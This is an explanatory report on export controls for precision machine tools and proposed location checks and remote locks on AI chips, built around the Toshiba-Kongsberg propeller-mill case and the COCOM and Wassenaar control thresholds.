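# Export-controlled machine tools as a precedent for location checks and remote locks on AI chips

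## Machine tools, AI chips and what locks on them are meant to do

Machine tools are powered machines that cut or shape metal, such as lathes and milling machines. AI chips are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres. Governments restrict exports of the most capable kinds of both, but these restrictions are weakest after the sale, when the buyer can send the product somewhere else. Location checks and remote locks are meant to make a device report its location or stop working, even when the person who holds it is the one taking it somewhere forbidden. Some machine-tool makers have been trying to do this since 2001 with relocation locks, which stop a machine from working after a move until the maker reauthorises it. For AI chips, such checks and locks exist mainly as proposals.

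### What a precision machine tool does

The body of a machine tool, with its slides, spindle and motors, holds the metal and the cutter. A separate computer, the CNC (computer numerical control) controller, steers them. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for the US Commerce Department, describes the controller as a dedicated computer that takes in the specifications of a part and moves the axes accordingly.

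Export rules treat a machine tool's body and its controller as related but separate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) list goods that the group's member states agree to control. A machine tool can fall under the list if, according to its maker's specifications, it can be fitted with electronics that coordinate two or more axes, so an exporter cannot avoid the list simply by shipping the body without its controller. Software that lets other electronics act as a controller is listed separately.

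An axis is a direction in which the machine can slide or turn. A five-axis machine has three straight axes and two rotary ones, and what it can make depends on how those axes are used as well as how many there are. *Is Your Shop Ready for 5-Axis Machining*, a guide from the machine maker GROB, distinguishes two ways of using them. In "3+2" work, the rotary axes move only between cuts, to bring another face of the part within reach. In simultaneous work, they keep moving during the cut so that the tool can follow a curved surface. The controller makes this possible by calculating the next position and the speed of each motion, and by adjusting those speeds relative to one another so that the combined movement traces the desired contour.

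Accuracy depends more on the body, although software can compensate for some of its errors. The usual measure is positioning accuracy, roughly how far a slide ends up from where the controller sent it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list covers lathes above a small size that do better than 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), about a tenth of the width of a human hair. It also covers milling machines that do better than the same figure, can move five axes at once, or have two rotary axes that can take part in contouring. For grinding machines the figure is 4 micrometres. Heat alone can spoil measurements this fine, so testers must keep the machine and their instruments at the same temperature for twelve hours beforehand. Governments may also accept an average that the maker calculates from measurements of five machines of the same model, in which case they rely largely on the maker's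 own declaration.

Both properties matter for weapons. The blades of a ship's propeller curve and twist along their length, and a cutter that can tilt as it travels can follow that surface without stopping. With fewer axes, the operator has to stop the machine and reposition the piece, which can introduce an error each time. A centrifuge for enriching uranium spins so fast that small faults in its parts make it vibrate, and similar faults in a missile's gyroscope cause guidance errors. Watts and colleagues list quiet propellers, turbine blades, gyroscope parts and nuclear weapons among the military products that need turning, milling or grinding machines. They also found licence applications for five-axis machines to make shoe-sole moulds and equipment for artificially inseminating cattle, and an official cannot tell from the machine itself which of these products it will make.

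### What an AI chip does

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Server manufacturers install several in each server, along with an ordinary processor, memory and network connections. Data centres then link many servers so that their chips can train one large model together. Firmware, the low-level software that the chip's maker supplies, controls how the chip starts and runs, somewhat as the controller does for a machine tool.

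States cite both misuse and rivalry as reasons to restrict these chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance as misuses. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, says states want to keep a lead in the most powerful chips. The United States imposed sweeping controls on exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They apply to chips above certain performance levels that contain American components or were made with American tools or software.

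Japan's national export control list now includes both machine tools and AI chips. METI's *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025), a trade ministry briefing on recent changes in security export control, describes a revision that took effect in May 2025. The revision's 21 additions included advanced chips for high-performance parallel computing and, under the heading of machine tools, machines that build metal parts layer by layer.

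A large machine tool weighs many tonnes and may stand in one spot for years, whereas an AI chip fits in a suitcase and travels a good deal before anyone uses it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. A lock triggered by any movement would therefore suit a milling machine better than a chip, unless someone armed it only after the chip had reached its data centre.

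### Licences, pledges and diversion

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer for a particular use. According to METI, Japan requires one for any product that meets the listed specifications, whatever its purpose or destination, even if the exporter is shipping it to its own factory abroad. Unlisted goods can also need a licence when there is reason to fear they will go into weapons.

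Officials seldom refuse a licence, at least on the American figures. Watts and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2007 the Commerce Department processed 217 applications to export five-axis machines. It approved 184, denied three and sent the other thirty back, mostly because applicants had not supplied details that officials wanted. These figures leave out sales that exporters never attempted because they expected trouble. Once a licence was granted, the control depended on what the buyer had promised.

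That promise is the end-use pledge, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to obtain before they authorise a transfer. The user states what the product is for and where it will stand, and gives an assurance that it will not serve a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear fuel programme. The machine's location is therefore part of the written agreement, whether or not the machine has a lock. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure the right to approve any later transfer to a third country. The list covers both new and second-hand goods.

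Re-export means sending a product from the first country of delivery to another. An in-country transfer means handing it to a different holder within the same country, and American rules cover that too. Either becomes diversion when the product reaches a user, use or country that its licence does not allow. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. Inspectors would have found the chips at the location given in the paperwork. The smuggler then shipped them to China. A single location check, even an accurate one, would not have prevented this.

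### Detecting, reporting, disabling and restoring

Debates about locks often conflate four technically separate functions: detecting a move, reporting a location, disabling a device and restoring it. A device may have any one of them without the others.

Detecting a move needs only a sensor that registers that the device has left its spot. Such a sensor may not distinguish a shift across the workshop from a trip across a border. Reporting a location means giving somebody else evidence of where the device is now. The leading proposal for chips uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A server sends the chip a short message, a "ping", and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. That can be enough to establish that a chip is not in China without revealing which building it is in. Avellar (2026)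 points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before they are put to use.

Disabling means stopping or limiting the device from afar, either by sending a command or by declining to renew a permission. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes the second method as an "operating licence". A security module on the chip checks for a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip if there is none. In another version, from CNAS's later working paper, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, then slows down or turns off. Restoring a disabled device is a matter of authority as much as engineering, because somebody has to decide which owners get their device back and on what evidence.

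A machine-tool relocation lock detects movement, disables the machine and provides a way to restore it. It need not report anything. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, when a detector on a machine from the Japanese maker Mazak senses movement, the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from the company. The maker does not have to find the machine, because an owner who wants to use it again must get in touch.

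Most current chip proposals cover only location reporting. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way of tracking chips through facility inspections, company attestations or pings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that ping software would only confirm a chip's approximate region. The Senate version is a partial exception because it orders a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treats this as a kill switch, but the provision only requires a study of whether such methods are feasible, not their installation.

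The difference in default determines who is worse off in a doubtful case. With a relocation lock, a false alarm leaves an honest factory idle until the code arrives, while a smuggler is left with a machine that does not run. With a reporting system, the chip keeps computing whatever the result, and an official has to act on the report. Avellar states that such checks detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would have to follow them up, and Avellar describes it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the most thorough recent assessment, says location checks produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

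The machine-tool lock most closely resembles the operating licence, not the location check. They still differ, because moving the machine triggers a relocation lock, while an operating licence depends on how much time has passed or how much work has been done. Evidence that relocation locks work well would support location checks only indirectly.

### Four routes of evasion

A false declaration at sale defeats the control before the product leaves the factory. The seller may understate what the machine can do, as in the 1980s sale of propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union. In 2008, Japanese investigators suspected the machine maker Horkos of similarly declaring machine tools as a lower grade that needed no licence, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008). The buyer may also lie about who it is. According to CNAS, a shell company costs a few thousand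 dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can need years to expose it. A relocation lock doesn't help if the machine goes straight to the forbidden factory, because it never moves again. A location check might catch a buyer's lie about the destination country, but not one about the machine's use.

Relocation locks address resale after delivery, where the first sale may be entirely honest. Maggard (2024), a C4ADS analyst, found brokers in third countries supplying Russian customers with used CNC machine tools from resellers abroad. The Malaysian chip case followed a similar path, except that the first buyer was already part of the scheme. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* presents the lock as an answer to builders' lack of control over what happens to their machines in the resale market.

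Defeat of the device covers anything an owner does to the lock itself, such as bypassing the sensor, replacing the controller, forging a chip's reply or extracting a key. The owner has the device, and usually the time and privacy to work on it. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS concedes that commercial chip security is not normally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. As an intermediate step, it proposes that chips at least show lasting traces of tampering, which helps only if an inspector can examine the chips in person.

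Buyers can avoid a lock by getting an unlocked product from another supplier. Watts and colleagues concluded that by 2009 China and Taiwan could both build five-axis milling machines with straight-line accuracy comparable to American ones, though they did not find the same for grinding machines. American producers estimated that they lost $95.8 million in sales to export controls between 2005 and 2008, often to German and French rivals. One company accounted for $65 million of that, and the estimate concerns the burden of licensing, not locks. But Mazak's American president acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors. For chips, the worry is that foreign firms will design their products to avoid American suppliers.

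Sources on these routes are uneven. Court files, from the propeller-machine case to recent chip prosecutions, give the most detail on how people evade controls, but only for schemes that investigators uncovered. Control lists record what governments set out to stop. Evidence on how locks behave in ordinary workshops comes mainly from makers, exporters and owners, most of whom have a commercial interest in the answer. Trade data on Russia since 2022 trace machines across borders but reveal much less about what happened to them afterwards. Researchers have directly tested the timing of chips' replies and studied the security of remote disablement, but under conditions they chose. The reactions of governments, chipmakers and buyers help show whether anyone will accept a lock that works.

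## The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large machines for milling ships' propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The sale broke the rules of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the US and its allies restricted exports to communist states until 1994. Both companies got their export papers by describing the goods as simpler than they were. Police, lawyers and intelligence officers later reconstructed the deal in enough detail for us to examine at which steps a lock on the machines might have made a difference.

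### Two sales to a Leningrad shipyard

Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade agency, asked the Moscow office of a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find suppliers of milling machines. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, dates this approach to autumn 1979, while Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, puts it early in 1980. Both dates may be right, since Soviet officials dropped hints in both years, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarises an investigation by a law firm that Toshiba hired. Soviet officials had approached Toshiba Machine once before, in the mid-1970s, but it refused, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the order. This time the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

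Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of Japan's export officials, so a much larger trading house, C. Itoh, took over as export agent. The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg. Wicken could not establish why, but Kongsberg had recently won a big Soviet order, and the division that made its controllers was losing money. Bernhard John Green, the British sales manager who led Kongsberg's negotiators, later argued that the firm would never have won the contract if it had followed COCOM's rules.

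Wrubel lists five contracts from 1981. Under the first, C. Itoh would deliver the four machines, with spare parts and service for five years. In the next two, Kongsberg's trading company agreed to provide control equipment and service to Tekmashimport, and to supply Toshiba Machine with the controllers to be fitted. The last two gave Wako Koeki its finder's fee. The machines cost about $17 million. Wicken dates Kongsberg's contract to 24 April 1981 and values it at about $2 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $10.4 million for Kongsberg's business, but that appears to be the price of a second Toshiba sale.

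The machines, model MBP-110, stood two storeys high. They could shape propellers up to 11 metres across and coordinate nine axes at once. Wicken gives their weight as 100 to 120 tonnes each, while King's College London gives it as more than 220,000 kilograms. The higher figure is probably a unit error, since 220,000 pounds is almost exactly 100 tonnes.

COCOM allowed companies to export controllers to the Soviet Union only if they coordinated two axes. On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine therefore applied to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the forerunner of METI, to export a two-axis "TDP 70/110", a model missing from its brochures. It named an electric power utility in Leningrad as the user. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was exporting the two-axis version of its NC2000, a controller it had designed for eastern customers. Neither country's customs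 service was equipped to inspect such goods, so officials relied on what the companies wrote. When Soviet officials visited the Japanese plant, Toshiba Machine's engineers showed them the simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone home.

Accounts differ on where the machines got their full capability. The contract that Wrubel describes required Toshiba Machine to fit the controllers before shipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that the two companies downgraded the machines for shipment and that Kongsberg employees converted them back in Leningrad. Both accounts could be true if the controllers were shipped with the machines but had most of their functions disabled.

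The companies delivered the machines to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and the shipyard used them to make ship propellers. Two were in place by December 1983. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over eighteen months to install the machines, and Kongsberg staff trained the operators.

By then, Toshiba Machine had sold the yard four smaller, five-axis machines under an agreement that King's College London dates to April 1983. They cost $10.7 million, and the papers described them as drilling machines. Kongsberg had no part in the deal. All four were running by late 1984. The two sales totaled eight machines and about $28 million, although several newspapers reported $17 million for all eight. Toshiba Machine later supplied parts and software.

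### An insider's letter and sixteen months of denials

Kumagai, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, lost his job and wrote to COCOM in December 1985 describing what he knew. Japanese officials said that he had first demanded money for his silence. Kumagai said he acted for the security of Japan and the free world, according to a headline indexed in the Congressional Record's *Toshiba Corp* (1987).

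Some accounts say the letter went to MITI instead. According to Wicken, it could have reached both, because COCOM informed Japan of it that same month. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine early in 1986 but made no progress, because the executives all told the same false story. Employees meanwhile burned documents in the factory furnaces, and MITI closed its inquiry.

American intelligence revived the matter. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld, dates the first reports of the Soviet purchases to the first half of 1986. The US protested to Japan, which denied the allegation. Fred Ikle, an under secretary of defence, tried again in December with better evidence, but the Japanese government used information from Toshiba to reject it. In late January 1987 the Americans put the case to their allies at a COCOM meeting in Paris. A month later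 Norway opened a police investigation, while Japan denied the allegation again.

Pentagon officials maintained that they had worked from a series of clues and not from a letter. Kumagai's letter seems to have come first, but it did not lead to an effective investigation. It took press reports in March 1987 and continued American pressure to bring one about. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine's premises on 30 April, sixteen months after the letter, and Japan admitted the breach over the following weeks.

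### Charges, fines and a ban on service

The Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in March 1988. As the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains, prosecutors could not charge them with selling the machines because a three-year time limit had run out before the arrests. The convictions concerned parts and software supplied later. The executives received suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The court fined the company 2 million yen (about $15,700), less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines.

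MITI imposed a heavier penalty, barring Toshiba Machine from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London estimates that this cost over $100 million. The ban covered spare parts and servicing as well as new machines. C. Itoh lost the right to export machine tools to the bloc for three months, and Wako Koeki got a warning letter. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, though the company insisted that they had known nothing of the sales.

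In Norway the police at first charged only Green, with giving the trade ministry false information. Breaking COCOM's rules was not in itself a crime under Norwegian law, and Wicken reports that the charge applied to nobody else because Green had signed the application and his superior at the time did not know of the falsification. A time limit was also an obstacle; the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) puts it at two years. By October three people had been charged. The government had meanwhile closed Kongsberg's trading company, and Kongsberg had stopped all hardware and software support for equipment already in the East.

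Both countries then tightened their laws. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, which lengthened the time limit for prosecution to match, and Norway proposed a limit of ten years.

The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. The administration opposed mandatory sanctions, and the White House (1987) argued that the real problem was weak national export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports that Japanese officials also objected, saying that stopping such exports was their job, not Congress's. Congress nevertheless passed a trade bill with sanctions against the firms in August 1988, and the president signed it.

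### What the Norwegian police found

Under American pressure, the Norwegian police examined all of Kongsberg's eastern sales. In October 1987 they reported that manufacturers elsewhere in western Europe had spent a decade selling the Soviet Union milling machines with Kongsberg controllers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, the suspected firms were Ratier-Forest in France; Schiess, Dorries and Donauwerke in West Germany; Innocenti in Italy; and KTM in Britain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, the police also gave the US information that American companies might have broken the rules. Of the governments the police asked for help, only West Germany's had cooperated. Officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed many of the relevant documents.

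The police examined 141 controllers sold between 1974 and 1987 and judged that 112 of them, all but the 29 built for two axes, broke COCOM's rules. Kongsberg had sold 32 of the 112 before 1976, when COCOM's members disagreed about what the rules covered, and the police did not blame the company for those. Another 55 were three-axis controllers, which Kongsberg had sold without applying for licences, although western governments commonly granted them to exporters who applied.

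Wicken counts 17 controllers that gave Soviet industry a capability that export rules were meant to deny it. Three were programmable units for a plant at Volgodonsk. The other 14, ordered around 1980 and 1981, could control five or nine axes. Toshiba's machines used four of these, and French machines from Forest Line, Ratier-Forest's successor, used ten. By that count, the French case involved more machines than the better-known Toshiba case.

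### The dispute over quieter submarines

Submarine propellers make noise that can be detected at great distances, and US officials said the new machines had let the Soviet navy make quieter ones. One official told the Los Angeles Times (*Norwegian Calls Soviet Arms Bid 'a Good Deal'*) that Soviet submarines had become at least ten times quieter; others said twenty. Senator Jesse Helms claimed that the distance at which NATO could hear them had fallen from 200 miles to ten. Estimates of the cost of repairing the damage started at $1 billion. One Pentagon official put it at $25 to $30 billion, and King's College London cites a range that reaches $100 billion. The figures vary so widely that they are better read as claims made to support an argument than as measurements.

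Toshiba responded that French machines had reached the Soviet Union before its own. Its employees had seen equipment from the French company Forest Line there while installing Toshiba's machines in 1983. Some reported that a French machine at the Baltic shipyard was milling a "very twisted propeller", a shape that suits a quiet submarine. An American official agreed that the French machines had been there, but told the Los Angeles Times that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in".

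The Norwegian police findings support Toshiba's account of the French machines. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers for five-axis French machines, some of which went to the Baltic yard. The buyers mostly used the machines to make ships' propellers, turbine blades and propeller models.

The American official's point about timing is weaker. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, and researchers at Norway's defence research establishment estimated that their noise halved every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about thirteen years without any help from Japanese machines, although the two figures may be based on different measures of noise. In 1985 Norway's chief of defence named four new classes of submarine that were quieter than older ones. One of them, the Oscar class, appeared in 1981, before Toshiba Machine had delivered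 any machines. US authorities later made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

The best evidence on the American side is an anecdote. US submarines followed a noisy Soviet submarine into port, and it was much quieter when it put to sea again some time later. A new propeller would explain the change, but so would other work done in port.

There are also technical reasons for doubt. A submarine's noise comes from its machinery, its propeller and the water flowing over its hull, and Wicken infers that in nuclear boats the machinery was the main source. A good propeller also doesn't require a nine-axis machine. American manufacturers still did much of the work by hand in the 1980s, and both Norwegian and American experts seem to have thought that Soviet industry could do the same. But handwork is slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines.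 The Norwegian government concluded that the machines mattered because they allowed the yard to make many quiet propellers, rather than because they made such propellers possible.

It is unclear which machines the yard used for submarines. Wrubel reports that US officials came to believe it used the smaller, five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the nine-axis sale, which caused the uproar, was the less harmful of the two, and the effect on submarines is unlikely to have begun before 1984.

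Everyone in this argument had a stake in it. The Pentagon's export-control officials were fighting a bill to loosen controls, and the CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department leaked intelligence on the case to argue for more spending on submarines. Toshiba had $2.3 billion of annual American sales to protect, and Norway faced demands for compensation. The claim about output has the best support. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy fit better propellers sooner, but the evidence does not show that the sale was the main reason Soviet submarines became quiet.

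### Where a lock might have intervened

None of the eight machines had a relocation lock, which makers began to fit only about twenty years later. Suppose each had carried one and Toshiba Machine had held the codes.

A location check would have made no difference to the licence, because officials were approving a machine that existed only on paper. The false and real destinations were both in Leningrad, so confirming the city or country would not have exposed the lie. That would have required a check precise enough to tell a power utility from a shipyard, and someone to compare the result with an exact address.

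The lock would then have tripped on the way to Leningrad, as intended, and the machines would have arrived unable to run. But Toshiba Machine would have sent the codes to its own engineers, who were at the yard to set the machines up. After that, the lock would have had no movement to detect, because the machines were already at the forbidden site. Some may have been moved later, since King's College London notes a dispute about where the nine-axis machines were. Toshiba Machine would presumably have unlocked any that were moved before the scandal broke.

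Giving the codes to someone other than the seller helps little if the seller remains that party's only source of information. MITI, the obvious candidate, had already accepted the false papers and would probably have released the lock on the basis of the same papers. In 1986 it took the company's word again.

A keyholder who refused to unlock the machine until they had seen it installed would have been a real obstacle. An inspector could hardly have mistaken a two-storey propeller mill in a shipyard for equipment at a power utility. The Soviet authorities might well have refused the visit, but then the machine would have stayed locked. The inspection provides most of the protection, and the lock adds a penalty for refusing it, which an ordinary end-use pledge lacks.

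Even so, a lock triggered by a motion sensor would not have prevented the violation, because the machines became illegal in Leningrad when Kongsberg's employees restored the functions that the companies had disabled for the journey. A lock on the extra axes that only an outside body could open would have been more relevant, and closer to the operating licence proposed for AI chips. But Kongsberg had built the controller and was doing the conversion, so it could have left out such a lock or brought software that ignored it. The outside body would also have needed control over the software and a way to check what was actually running.

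Refusing later service is the only measure that governments tried. Both makers' support ended in the spring of 1987, more than three years after the first two machines were installed, when trained operators were already at work. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any machine stopped working as a result. Soviet engineers may have been able to manage without help. The police thought that a repair shop Kongsberg had sold to Volgodonsk from 1978 probably enabled them to upgrade simple controllers on their own, though this had not been proven.

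Refusing service in 1983 would have had a much greater effect, because the machines took six visits to install and the buyers had contracted for five years of service. But at that point, the people who knew where the machines were going were the ones providing the service. A permission that expired unless renewed would have faced the same delay if the keyholder had waited for proof of wrongdoing. If the keyholder had acted on Kumagai's letter alone, the machines would have been stopped after up to two years in place. A rule requiring a new inspection at every renewal would not have depended on an informer, and might have caught the first machines within a year.

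The Soviet Union also had another supplier, the French company Forest Line, from which it had five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers on order in the same period. Even a lock that worked perfectly might have sent more business to France if only Toshiba's products had it, as Toshiba Machine believed its refusal had done in the 1970s.

### How typical the case was

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were unusual offenders because they were large, respected manufacturers. Wicken notes that most known cases of illegal technology exports to the East involved small firms or individuals, who usually sent the goods through a third country. In little more than two years after tightening enforcement in 1982, American authorities uncovered 2,851 attempts, together worth $177 million, or about $62,000 each on average. Toshiba Machine's first contract alone was worth $17 million, though the comparison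 is rough because the American figures cover high technology of every kind. When a middleman arranges a diversion, the maker may know nothing about it and would then have good reason to withhold an unlock code. The Toshiba-Kongsberg case offers no evidence on how well a relocation lock would work against such diversions.

The case also doesn't show how often makers colluded. Investigators learned of these sales because an employee fell out with his firm and the US kept pressing after Japan had closed its inquiry. The Norwegian police found the other controllers because they were already in Kongsberg's archives as a result of the scandal. Similar sales by companies without a disaffected employee may never have surfaced. The surviving account also has gaps. Toshiba paid for the most detailed investigation of its own subsidiary, and by October 1987 Japan had still not let the Norwegian police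 interview the Japanese participants.

This one case, however, shows that the maker will not always support the control. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg got their products past two national licensing systems and installed them at a forbidden site. The first warning from an insider came more than four years after the false application. A lock would not have stopped them if they, or officials who relied on their word, had held the code.

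## What COCOM and Wassenaar controlled, and what the lists achieved

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg falsified their paperwork because their products exceeded a limit that COCOM's members had agreed on. Locks on exported devices also require a limit of this kind, to determine which devices need a lock. Governments have set and revised such limits for machine tools for decades, first through COCOM and since 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

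### How COCOM decided

COCOM began work in Paris in January 1950. Wrubel describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". No treaty bound its members, who numbered fifteen by the mid-1980s, and they kept its proceedings and lists secret. Exporters had to infer what was on the lists from the ones their own governments published. COCOM kept separate lists for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses.

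COCOM members decided by unanimity. If a government wanted to let a company sell a listed product to a communist state, it asked the others for an exception, and a single objection was enough to stop the sale. The others had eighteen days to answer, with a possible two-week extension. For the less sensitive items, about half of the dual-use list, each government could decide alone.

Enforcement was up to the members. COCOM had a secretariat of about a dozen people, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no penalties for governments that ignored it. A government could also make a sale without telling the others. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American machine-tool maker, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry, then relented because France could supply them, and asked COCOM for an exception. Investigators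 found that France had already exported such presses to the Soviet Union without consulting COCOM. But France never admitted it, so COCOM refused the exception because there was no acknowledged rival supplier, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

Some members also had more trade to lose than others. Trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports but between 2% and 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States kept a longer list than COCOM's, and only 124 of its 214 categories matched COCOM's. It was also the only member that controlled re-exports.

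### From counting axes to the end of COCOM

COCOM's two-axis limit for controllers was looser in practice, since western governments commonly licensed three-axis ones. Five axes was a different matter.

Accuracy also mattered, and *Dual-Use List Definitions*, an older set of rules for such lists, describes how to test it. The operator keeps the other axes at mid-travel, runs the slide at full speed, and stops it at a series of targets along its length. Japanese makers still follow much the same procedure.

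After the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, controls tightened most clearly at the national level. Japan allowed more time for prosecutions and hired more licensing staff. According to Wrubel, Japan had thirty people handling 200,000 licences a year, twenty of them added after the scandal broke. The original ten would have had to handle about eighty licences each per working day, which helps explain why nobody closely examined a "TDP 70/110". Norway had six officials, while the United States had 620 people in licensing, inspection and enforcement.

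The changes to COCOM itself that Wrubel records are mostly proposals. The United States wanted a committee of military experts to help decide what belonged on the list, since only France and the United States formally took military advice on licences. Other proposals were a standard statement of destination on shipping papers, inspections at manufacturers' plants, and closer cooperation with Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, neutral countries through which listed goods reached the East. A Japanese inspector at Toshiba Machine's plant might have noticed that the machine had nine axes, although the company was careful to demonstrate its full functions only after working hours.

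COCOM ended in 1994 because its members no longer wanted to treat Russia as the adversary. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they decided to help remove the obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. The members, by then seventeen, began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their existing controls until they agreed on one in December 1995. COCOM's atomic energy list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is why two separate sets of rules for machine tools exist today.

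### The Wassenaar limits

Wassenaar's members agree on the control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license an export. No member can veto another's sale, whereas any COCOM member could block an exception that another government requested. The agreed technical thresholds appear in members' laws, including the EU (2025) control list of November 2025. The machine-tool entries set a threshold for "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is roughly how closely a slide returns to the same spot when it approaches from the same side. A machine needs a licence if at least one of its linear axes matches or beats the figure below.

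| Type of machine | Simultaneous axes | Travel under 1 m | Travel of 1 m to under 4 m | Travel of 4 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning (lathes) | Two or more | 0.9 µm | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Milling | Three straight and one rotary | 0.9 µm | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Milling | Five or more | 0.9 µm | 1.4 µm | 6.0 µm |
| Grinding | Three or four | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Grinding | Five or more | 1.1 µm | 1.4 µm | 6.0 µm |

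The figures are in micrometres (µm). The higher figure for long five-axis machines makes the control stricter, because less precise machines also need a licence. That suits very large mills like those Toshiba Machine sold to Leningrad. The entries leave out machines that can make only certain products, such as gears, crankshafts, engraved jewellery or false teeth.

The table does not include ordinary three-axis milling machines. A training course from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association compares a three-axis and a four-axis machining centre with identical slides, two of which are precise enough to meet the limit. Only the four-axis model, which has an added rotary axis, needs a licence under the Wassenaar entry, although the know-how for building the slides is controlled for both. A buyer could later add a rotary table to the three-axis machine. The association has separate guidance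 for members on adding one to a machine that is already abroad, and the EU list covers tables that both rotate and tilt as separate products.

Japan's rules about relocation locks are based on the nuclear-related control, which uses the older measure of positioning accuracy. Its accuracy limit for milling machines is 6 µm, but it also covers five-axis mills almost regardless of their accuracy. A fairly inaccurate five-axis mill can therefore be uncontrolled under the Wassenaar entry and still need a licence as a nuclear-related product.

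### How one machine can pass one test and fail the other

Both measures come from the same kind of test. An operator moves a slide to a series of target points, at least five per metre, reaching each point five times from each direction. A laser measures how far from the target the slide stops. For each point and direction, the five stops give an average error and a standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much the stops vary.

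The nuclear list still uses the 1988 edition of the international standard, ISO 230-2, to define positioning accuracy. The tester adds 3*s* to the average at each point and takes the highest result anywhere on the axis, then subtracts 3*s* from each average and takes the lowest. The difference between these two results is the positioning accuracy. Repeatability depends only on *s*. The tester calculates 4*s* at each point, finds the largest value for each direction of travel, and reports the smaller of the two.

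A hypothetical four-axis milling machine has 800 mm of travel on each of its three linear axes. The screw that drives each slide is slightly inaccurate, so the average error grows steadily from 0 at one end to 6 µm at the other. On the return pass, slack in the mechanism makes every stop 1 µm lower. But each slide stops very consistently, with an *s* of 0.2 µm everywhere.

- Repeatability is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 µm. This is better than 0.9 µm, so the machine needs a licence under the Wassenaar entry.
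- Positioning accuracy is (6.0 + 0.6) − (−1.0 − 0.6) = 8.2 µm. This is worse than 6 µm, so the machine is free under the nuclear-related entry.

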